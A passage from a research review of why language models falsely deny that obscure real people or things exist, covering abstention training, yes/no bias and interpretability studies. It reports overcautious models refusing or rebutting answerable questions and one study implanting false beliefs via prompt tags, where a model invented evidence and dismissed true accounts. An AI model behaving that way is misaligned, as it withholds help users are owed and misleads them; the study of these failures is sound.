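The training also interfered with ordinary questions. Hu and colleagues mixed some of these back in, and the resulting model caught 86.7% of the false premises while rebutting only 1.4% of the ordinary questions. But ordinary questions are easier to recognise than the edited partners in the matched pairs. On those pairs, a small model called OPT-350M had precision and recall of about 65%, which implies that it marked about a third of the true questions as false. Larger models did better. The annotators also had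 to write obviously false premises, so even a high score would be weak evidence of how a model treats an obscure but real person.

CoCoNot, which Brahman and colleagues released in 2024, has its own contrast examples, which are requests that resemble ones a model should decline but that it should answer. The Tülu 3 results suggest that such examples need to closely match the form of the requests with false premises. A contrast example about medicine, for instance, does nothing to stop a model from associating "When did X invent Y?" with a denial.

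To prevent false denials of obscure people, a developer could apply the same idea by pairing every invented botanist in the training data with a real one. If the model has never learned of the real botanist, training it to give her university would encourage fabrication by teaching it to state things it doesn't know. "I don't know" is the better target, and it should also be the target for unfamiliar invented names, because the model can't tell the two apart. The model would then flatly deny that someone exists only when it has positive evidence, such as a complete list of presidents.

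### Training on "I don't know"

In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues developed an early method for teaching models to admit ignorance. They first had a model answer every question in a training set. They then trained it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In a variant, an expression of uncertainty replaces the answer to each question the model got wrong. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) still uses a version of the method and notes that others have widely adopted it.

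After this training, the models refused 87–99% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable ones, including a set about made-up concepts. Models with ordinary training refused 1–35%. But a model that refused everything would have scored 100%, and the study's main accuracy measure doesn't expose that problem either, because it is

correct answers ÷ questions the model chose to answer.

Suppose a model attempts 100 questions about real things and gets 60 right. After training, it attempts only 30 of them and gets 27 right. Its accuracy on the questions it attempts has risen from 60% to 90%, but it gives fewer than half as many correct answers.

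Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, measured that loss directly. Their over-conservativeness score is

questions answered correctly before training but with "I don't know" after it ÷ all questions answered correctly before training.

They also defined a prudence score, roughly the share of questions beyond the model's knowledge that it now declines. The table gives both scores for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two sets of general-knowledge questions. The training examples came from the first set, TriviaQA.

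| Method | Prudence, TriviaQA | Over-conservativeness, TriviaQA | Prudence, Non-AmbigQA | Over-conservativeness, Non-AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 34% | 13% | 20% | 5% |
| "I don't know" if fewer than 1 in 10 tries were right | 48% | 10% | 31% | 10% |
| The same, with confidence stated in words | 59% | 11% | 51% | 14% |
| A separate example for each of the ten tries | 68% | 16% | 65% | 24% |

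The most prudent method also withheld the largest share of the answers that the model had previously got right, almost a quarter on Non-AmbigQA. The worst result came from multiple-choice questions. After Yang and colleagues added 284 of these to the training data, the last method's over-conservativeness reached 45%, and the model's accuracy fell to 34%, from 47% before any honesty training.

On TriviaQA, having the model state its confidence in words made it much more prudent than a bare instruction did, and slightly less over-conservative, so the trade-off was not fixed. Training the model to give the correct answer to every question, including ones it couldn't have known, cut its accuracy to 88% on 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered correctly.

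These losses are mostly honest but unhelpful abstentions, since the training examples used replies such as "I'm not able to provide an answer". But one of the paper's examples shows how a denial can follow. Before training, the model answered that Thomas Edison was not afraid of the dark, contradicting the answer key. After training, it apologised that it could not answer, then added that the claim was "not accurate" because there was no record of such a fear. Yang and colleagues, who consider the answer key doubtful, present this reply as a sign of flexibility. However, the trained model still inferred that the claim was false from the lack of a record.

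### Rewarding abstention

More recent work mostly uses reinforcement learning. A common scheme trains models with the rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend for scoring tests, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *r* for abstaining.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate values of *r* could substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Wei and colleagues (not the SimpleQA team) in which a three-way reward cut hallucination rates by 19.1%. However, *KARL* (2026) concludes that methods that explicitly reward abstention still make models refuse too often and lower their overall accuracy.

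*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives enough detail to calculate how many correct answers the training loses. The reward is 1 for a reply that is either correct or openly uncertain and 0 for an incorrect one. After training, the model Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Per 100 questions, correct answers therefore fell from about 22 to about 18, and wrong answers fell from nearly 78 to about 27. Many users would accept that exchange if the abstentions were real admissions of uncertainty.

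*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search for information, adjusts the reward during training. For each question *q*, it sets

*r*(*q*) = *R*(*q*) − *P*,

where *R*(*q*) depends on how often the model could answer the question before this training, and *P* rises when the model is abstaining too much. In severe cases of over-abstention, *r* approaches −1, so "I don't know" earns less than a wrong answer. This pushes the model back towards answering, but it also briefly rewards the guessing that the method is meant to prevent.

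### Evidence that models object too little

Honesty training does not seem to have made models generally too sceptical. If it had, they would abstain and correct users too often, but much of the evidence shows them doing so too rarely. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer, and most models failed to abstain on many of them. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

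They also tested versions of Tülu 3 saved after each stage of post-training. The first two stages, training on example replies and then on preferred ones, increased abstention for most kinds of unanswerable question. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced it. Two models trained to reason before answering abstained on average 24% less than the models they were built from. Letting them reason at greater length generally improved their accuracy but did not improve abstention, and often made it worse. Their reasoning often expressed uncertainty that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap between what reasoning models can detect and what appears in their answers.

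Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only definite answers discourages abstention. If the model gave correct answers instead, false denials would become less common, but it could also replace an "I don't know" with a denial. In the Minecraft study by Thakur and colleagues, when reasoning made models give up an honest abstention, they most often gave a denial instead. A decline in abstention is therefore weak evidence of a decline in false denials.

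Models also let many false claims pass. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) presented eight models with 300 false premises, first alone and then within routine tasks such as drafting a document. The models corrected 80–99% of the premises when they stood alone, but dropped 19–90% of those corrections within tasks. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% in isolation but only 10% within tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 99% to 68%. Part of the drop is reasonable, because the task prompts also discouraged unrequested comments.

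These results are compatible with the unwarranted rebuttals that SURF found. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 appear in both studies, and each wrongly contradicted some true statements and accepted some false ones. A model that responds to the form of a request can make both errors. Making it generally more or less argumentative would reduce one error and increase the other, whereas paired examples address the cue itself. But all 300 premises were false, so this test doesn't measure how often the same models reject true premises in similar tasks.

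### How the graders treat denials

Few of these studies can distinguish a denial from a hedge. Yang and colleagues used a program to search the replies for set phrases and counted any match as "I don't know". The phrases include "not familiar with", which suggests ignorance, but also "not make sense" and "however, i must point out", which usually introduce a rebuttal.

This matters most in one of their tests, where the model must say who wrote each of 1,000 real scientific papers published in 2023 that it was unlikely to know. A reply such as "However, I must point out that no such paper exists" would be a false denial, yet it would raise the model's prudence score. The three trained versions that took account of the model's confidence scored 80–87%. Most of their abstentions probably used the apology from their training examples, but the score doesn't measure this.

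The yes-or-no judge that Kirichenko and colleagues used can't distinguish a denial from an admission of ignorance, and the refusal rates in *R-Tuning* don't distinguish them either. FalseQA separates rebuttals from ordinary answers, but it isn't designed to measure hedging. The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* is more promising because it requires the model to express uncertainty explicitly. If the grader applies this rule correctly, a flat denial that a real thing exists should receive no reward.

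The SURF rubric comes closest to measuring denials because it scores replies for contradicting true statements, but it doesn't separate denials of existence from other unwarranted corrections. The study by Thakur and colleagues is still the clearest example of labeling abstentions and denials separately, which anyone training a model with abstention rewards also needs to do.

### Facts from after the cutoff

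A model can't learn from paired examples what happened after its training data end. One possible remedy is to put the new facts in the prompt and train the model to accept them. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried a similar approach to make models act on false facts, so that researchers can test how a model behaves when it holds a particular belief.

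Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They then put facts the model had not seen in training in the same tag and asked questions about them. They counted the model as believing a fact if it acted as if the fact were true and never mentioned that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the model did this 9% of the time before training and 86% of the time after training on 10,000 facts.

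The method worked least well on facts dated after the cutoff. On every test of whether the model used a fact in related tasks, the method did worse on these facts than separate training on each fact, because the model tended to attribute them to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger count that as a failure, but "according to the information provided, he was captured in January" would be a good answer for a user asking about recent news. The low score for later events therefore doesn't show that the model denied them.

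The training did leave the model's general sense of what is real mostly intact. Sutradhar and Roger measured this as

average probability of "real" for 24 real things − the same average for 24 fictional things,

and the result stayed high, whereas training on individual false facts reduced it. But the method also led the model to reject the truth when the prompt contradicted it. In one example, the model accepted the false fact in its prompt, invented supporting evidence and dismissed the true account as outdated. A chatbot trained this way might stop denying real news, but it would also accept any false report that reached the tag and could deny the truth on the strength of it. Sutradhar and Roger describe the method as a research tool and do not recommend it for deployed models.

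## Evidence from inside the model

Studies of training data can show how a model might have learned to contradict users, but not what happens inside it when it reads an unfamiliar name. Researchers have looked for causes inside the model in two ways. Some measure how readily models answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, and others examine a model's internal activity as it reads familiar and unfamiliar names. None of these studies counts false denials of existence, so their results can suggest why the error happens but not how often.

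### Early evidence of a bias towards "no"

In *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2024) gave three models a passage and a statement and asked whether the statement was true. They made two statements from each of 2,290 questions, one with the right answer and one with the wrong answer. Judging either statement takes the same information, so an unbiased model should make about as many errors on true statements as on false ones.

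All three models made more errors on true statements than on false ones. Leaving aside replies of "unknown", Mistral 7B rejected 57% of the true statements and accepted 27% of the false ones. The figures were 47% and 22% for ChatGPT, and 26% and 18% for GPT-4. In one case, ChatGPT denied that the answer to a question about quartz was "yes" and also denied that it was "no". The passages contained relevant facts, though, so the experiment is weak evidence of what models do when they rely on memory.

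*Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) looked for the bias toward "No" inside four small open models. A model contains many attention heads, components that control how much each word draws on the words before it. When the prompt told the model to answer "Yes" or "No", some heads gave more weight to "No", whatever the question. The 100 most biased heads overlapped by 74–80% across three kinds of task. Retraining such heads reduced the bias without reducing overall performance.

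### "No" as a substitute for missing knowledge

In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) then tested whether the bias depends on what a model knows. For four of their seven sets of questions, they first asked each model for a short answer, allowing it to reason and to reply "Unanswerable". This sorted the questions into those the model got right, those it got wrong and those it couldn't answer. They then turned each question into a yes-or-no question, using the right answer for half and a wrong answer from GPT-4o for the rest.

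The other three sets already consisted of yes-or-no questions, for which the model chose between a statement, its opposite and "I don't know". Song and colleagues shuffled the options three times and kept only the questions where the model's choice stayed the same.

They measured the leaning towards "no" with

gap = accuracy when the right answer is "no" − accuracy when it is "yes".

The table gives the gap in percentage points over all seven sets. In the multiple-choice version, the model picked one of two full statements instead of writing "yes" or "no".

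| Model | Model knows the answer | Model has it wrong | Model lacks the knowledge | Lacks the knowledge, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 31 | 64 | −15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34 | 56 | 83 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B | −15 | −6 | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 7 | 27 | −16 |

In every model, the gap was largest when the model lacked the knowledge to answer. These gaps also set a minimum error rate for questions whose true answer was "yes". Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a gap of 83 points means that Qwen got at most 17% of these questions right when it lacked the knowledge, and failed on at least 83%. The minimum was 64% for Llama and 27% for GPT-4o.

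Song and colleagues define their bias score as

½ × (gap in yes-or-no form − gap in multiple-choice form).

When knowledge was missing, this score was positive in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and question set. The paper concludes that models use "no" as a shortcut when they lack the answer, and that the form of the reply matters more than its meaning. Even labelling the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" reduced the gap in most cases, though not for Mistral.

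"Is there a journal called X?" is also a yes-or-no question, and models lack knowledge of most obscure journals, so the shortcut would produce a false denial even if nothing in the model represented the journal as unreal. The study asked about details such as who played a part in a sitcom, so applying it to existence questions is an inference, but the results of *PhantomBench* are consistent with it. Of the three small models that appear in both studies, Qwen has the largest gap and accepted the fewest invented concepts when asked whether they existed, while Mistral has the smallest gap and accepted the most. Some of Qwen's apparent ability to detect invented concepts may therefore be a tendency to answer "no".

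### Context, an "I don't know" option and reasoning

Song and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt: adding a relevant passage, offering "Unanswerable" as a third reply, or telling the model to think step by step. The next table shows the gap on yes-or-no questions the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

| Model | Plain question | With a relevant passage | With an "I don't know" option | With step-by-step reasoning |
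|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 17 | 5 | 54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83 | 41 | −3 | 79 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 7 | −13 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 15 | 0 | 42 |

The passage greatly reduced the gap in the three models that had a large one, but did not remove it. The "I don't know" option had a larger effect. On questions whose true answer was "yes", it converted 94% of Qwen's wrong "no" answers into abstentions, 79% of Llama's, 62% of GPT-4o's and 41% of Mistral's. It also converted a much smaller share of each model's correct "yes" answers, from 14% for Mistral to 43% for Llama.

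The option to say "I don't know" also leads models to withdraw correct answers to questions they can answer. Qwen withdrew 60% of its correct "no" answers to such questions, Llama 25%, and GPT-4o 7%. A user asking whether an obscure journal exists would probably still benefit from adding "or say that you don't know", since a false "no" is more misleading than an abstention.

Step-by-step reasoning increased the bias score in most cases. The gap itself grew in GPT-4o and Mistral but shrank slightly in Llama and Qwen. Qwen's bias score still rose because reasoning removed the model's leaning towards "no" on the multiple-choice version.

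Reasoning can lead a model to a wrong "no". When asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto, GPT-4o correctly answered "yes" if it replied immediately. When prompted to reason, it correctly named the author, Matt Cohen, but added that there was "no widely available information" that he had studied there, and answered "no". It is the same mistake to conclude that something does not exist because there is no record of it. Reasoning can also help models recall facts, as Calderon and colleagues found, so its overall effect could be to increase or reduce false denials.

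### Does the bias always favour "no"?

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar bias in five models, including the same version of GPT-4o, when the models judged opinions instead of facts. The models played survey respondents and judged statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They supported 74.5% of the statements when they answered on a scale from 0 to 10, but 60.7% when they answered "yes" or "no". Replacing those words with 1 and 0 also lowered support, so a preference for the word "no" can't be the whole explanation.

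In a second task, the same models judged news headlines. They classed 23% as positive when asked "Is this headline positive?", but 59% when asked "Is this headline negative?", where answering "no" classed the headline as positive.

More recent results are less uniform. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found that every combination of model and language it tested favoured "no" on plain questions, but negatively worded questions reversed the bias in 19 of 48 cases. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". It also reports that *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which used almost 38,000 variations of questions, found a bias towards "no" in English. People tend to have the opposite bias, agreeing with whatever a question asserts. Anyone measuring false denials therefore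 has to check the direction of the bias in each model.

### Features for known and unknown names

In the experiments on yes-or-no answers, researchers infer causes from a model's replies, while interpretability researchers examine the numbers the model computes before it replies. As a model reads a name, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Some features respond to a recognisable idea.

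In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method to look for signs that a model recognises a name. They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had two Gemma 2 models complete sentences about them, such as who directed a film. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

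They then recorded which features were active at the end of each name and gave every feature the score

share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it.

Reversing the subtraction gives features for unknown names. Some features worked for all four kinds of thing. One feature for known names responded to both "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", while one for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features for unknown names were also more active on songs released after the models' training cutoff.

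A feature that tracks recognition might still have no effect on the reply, so Ferrando and colleagues changed the activations and watched what happened. This is called steering. They replaced the activations *x* with

*x* + *αd*,

where *d* is the feature's direction and *α* sets the strength of the push. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost every question about unknown names. The same push made it decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The results for the larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

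The experiments also suggest how unfamiliarity could block recall. Some attention heads retrieve facts by attending to the name, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend to it less. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in versions of Gemma without chat training, but the features also affected the chat model. Post-training may therefore have taught the model to answer or decline based on a recognition signal it already had.

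### A default of "can't answer"

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model's computation with features that are easier to interpret, then mapped which features strengthened or weakened others as the model computed the first word of a reply.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not know, Haiku apologised and said it could not find "a definitive record" of a sports figure with that name. In the map, features related to sport pushed towards naming a sport, while a stronger group of "can't answer" features pushed towards the apology. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant switched on the "can't answer" group, so the group seems to be on by default. A group of "unknown name" features added to the effect.

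When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball". To test this account, the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, and Haiku named an apparently random sport. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

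Recognising a name can also switch off the default of declining to answer when the model lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write, and some of the known-name features were weakly active. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not confidently name a paper. The circuit can therefore lead the model to fabricate answers about famous people and to abstain when asked about obscure ones.

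### The prediction for obscure names

A simplified version of this circuit shows why obscure real names are a problem. Let *D* be the strength of the default, *R* the strength with which the model recognises a name, and *w* how strongly recognition suppresses the default. The model abstains when

*D* > *w* × *R*.

*R* is close to zero for an invented name and large for Michael Jordan. For a real botanist who appears in a few documents, *R* may be above zero but below *D* ÷ *w*, so the default stays on and the model gives the same reply about her as about an invented botanist. This fits the finding in *PhantomBench* that models treat rare concepts much like invented ones.

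*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides a more direct test with Polish names. Google's Gemma-4-12B declined to answer questions about 24% of the well-known athletes, 81% of the obscure real ones and 64% of the invented ones. With only 42 athletes in each group, the difference between 81% and 64% could be due to chance, but the model clearly did not answer more often about obscure real athletes than about invented ones.

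Brzezinka also steered the model along a direction that separates well-known names from unfamiliar ones. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" made the model refuse to answer questions about every well-known athlete. Pushing the other way stopped all refusals, and the model wrote fluent but invented biographies. Random pushes of the same size garbled the text but never produced a refusal.

Familiarity can't be the only influence, however. On a larger set of names, Gemma-4-12B declined 52–64% of questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities, which Brzezinka attributes to extra caution about biographies. Three other models (Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B) never declined in 1,600 replies each, even though their activations contained a signal of familiarity. Given a real name and an invented one, a simple classifier that read those activations ranked the real name as more familiar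 86–93% of the time, compared with at most 79% for classifiers that used only the spelling.

Other studies also found models that lack the default or override it. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some models often answer "unknown" about little-known names, while others always produce a confident biography. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, four chat models often gave false details about invented subjects, at rates that depended strongly on the kind of detail requested.

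### Does the model normally use these features?

The most serious challenge to the account is that steering may have a large effect only when the feature is set to unnaturally high values. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* reproduced the effect of Ferrando and colleagues' steering on the small Gemma 2 chat model, raising abstention on unknown names from 33% to 79%. But this steering pushed the feature far beyond any value it took on ordinary questions. Setting it to a high but natural value raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

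The study then copied natural values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Copying the unknown-name feature into a question about a known name reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in abstention. A broader direction, based on the average difference between known and unknown names, had a larger but inconsistent effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, inserting it reproduced 89% of the difference, but removing it eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, inserting it reproduced 27% and removing it eliminated 61%.

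Familiarity therefore seems to influence abstention, though probably through many parts of the model rather than a single one. The Anthropic results have similar caveats. The researchers needed unusually strong interventions, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline to answer a question about Michael Jordan.

Another test compared common and rare names for the same thing, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. Using the common name raised accuracy by about 11 points. Copying all the activations from the common name into the question with the rare name recovered nearly the whole gain, while copying only the known-name feature recovered none. A user who gets a denial might therefore try a more common name, although the test measured factual accuracy, not denials.

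### From "can't answer" to "does not exist"

The internal evidence explains "I don't know" better than it explains a false denial. Ferrando and colleagues found features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. An obscure real player and an invented one can both count as unknown, so the features are no basis for saying that either doesn't exist. The team also searched for replies with phrases about lacking information or access to it, so the replies they counted were mostly admissions of ignorance.

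A denial requires a further step, from failing to recall something to claiming that it doesn't exist. Learned phrasing could cause this step. In Haiku, the "can't answer" features are active both when the model says it lacks information and when it corrects or questions a user's premise. The same internal state can therefore precede either kind of reply, and rebuttals learned in post-training may make a denial more likely. The form of the question could have the same effect if "no" is the easiest way to express that the model has nothing to report.

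One result suggests that models don't simply answer "no" when a name is unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, and told it to answer yes or no. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the known-name feature changed its answers only slightly. The question was about the model's knowledge, not about existence, but the result suggests that a feature with a large effect on abstention can have a small effect on a direct yes-or-no answer.

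Existing data could help settle whether unfamiliarity produces denials. The judge in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* labelled rejections of a name or premise separately from expressions of uncertainty, before the study combined them. Counting the labels separately would show which kind of reply becomes more common under steering. A fuller experiment would vary familiarity within its natural range for obscure real names, and ask both whether each named thing exists and a question that assumes it does. If denials increased only on the existence questions, the yes-or-no form would be the likely cause, but if they increased on both, learned rebuttals would be a better explanation.
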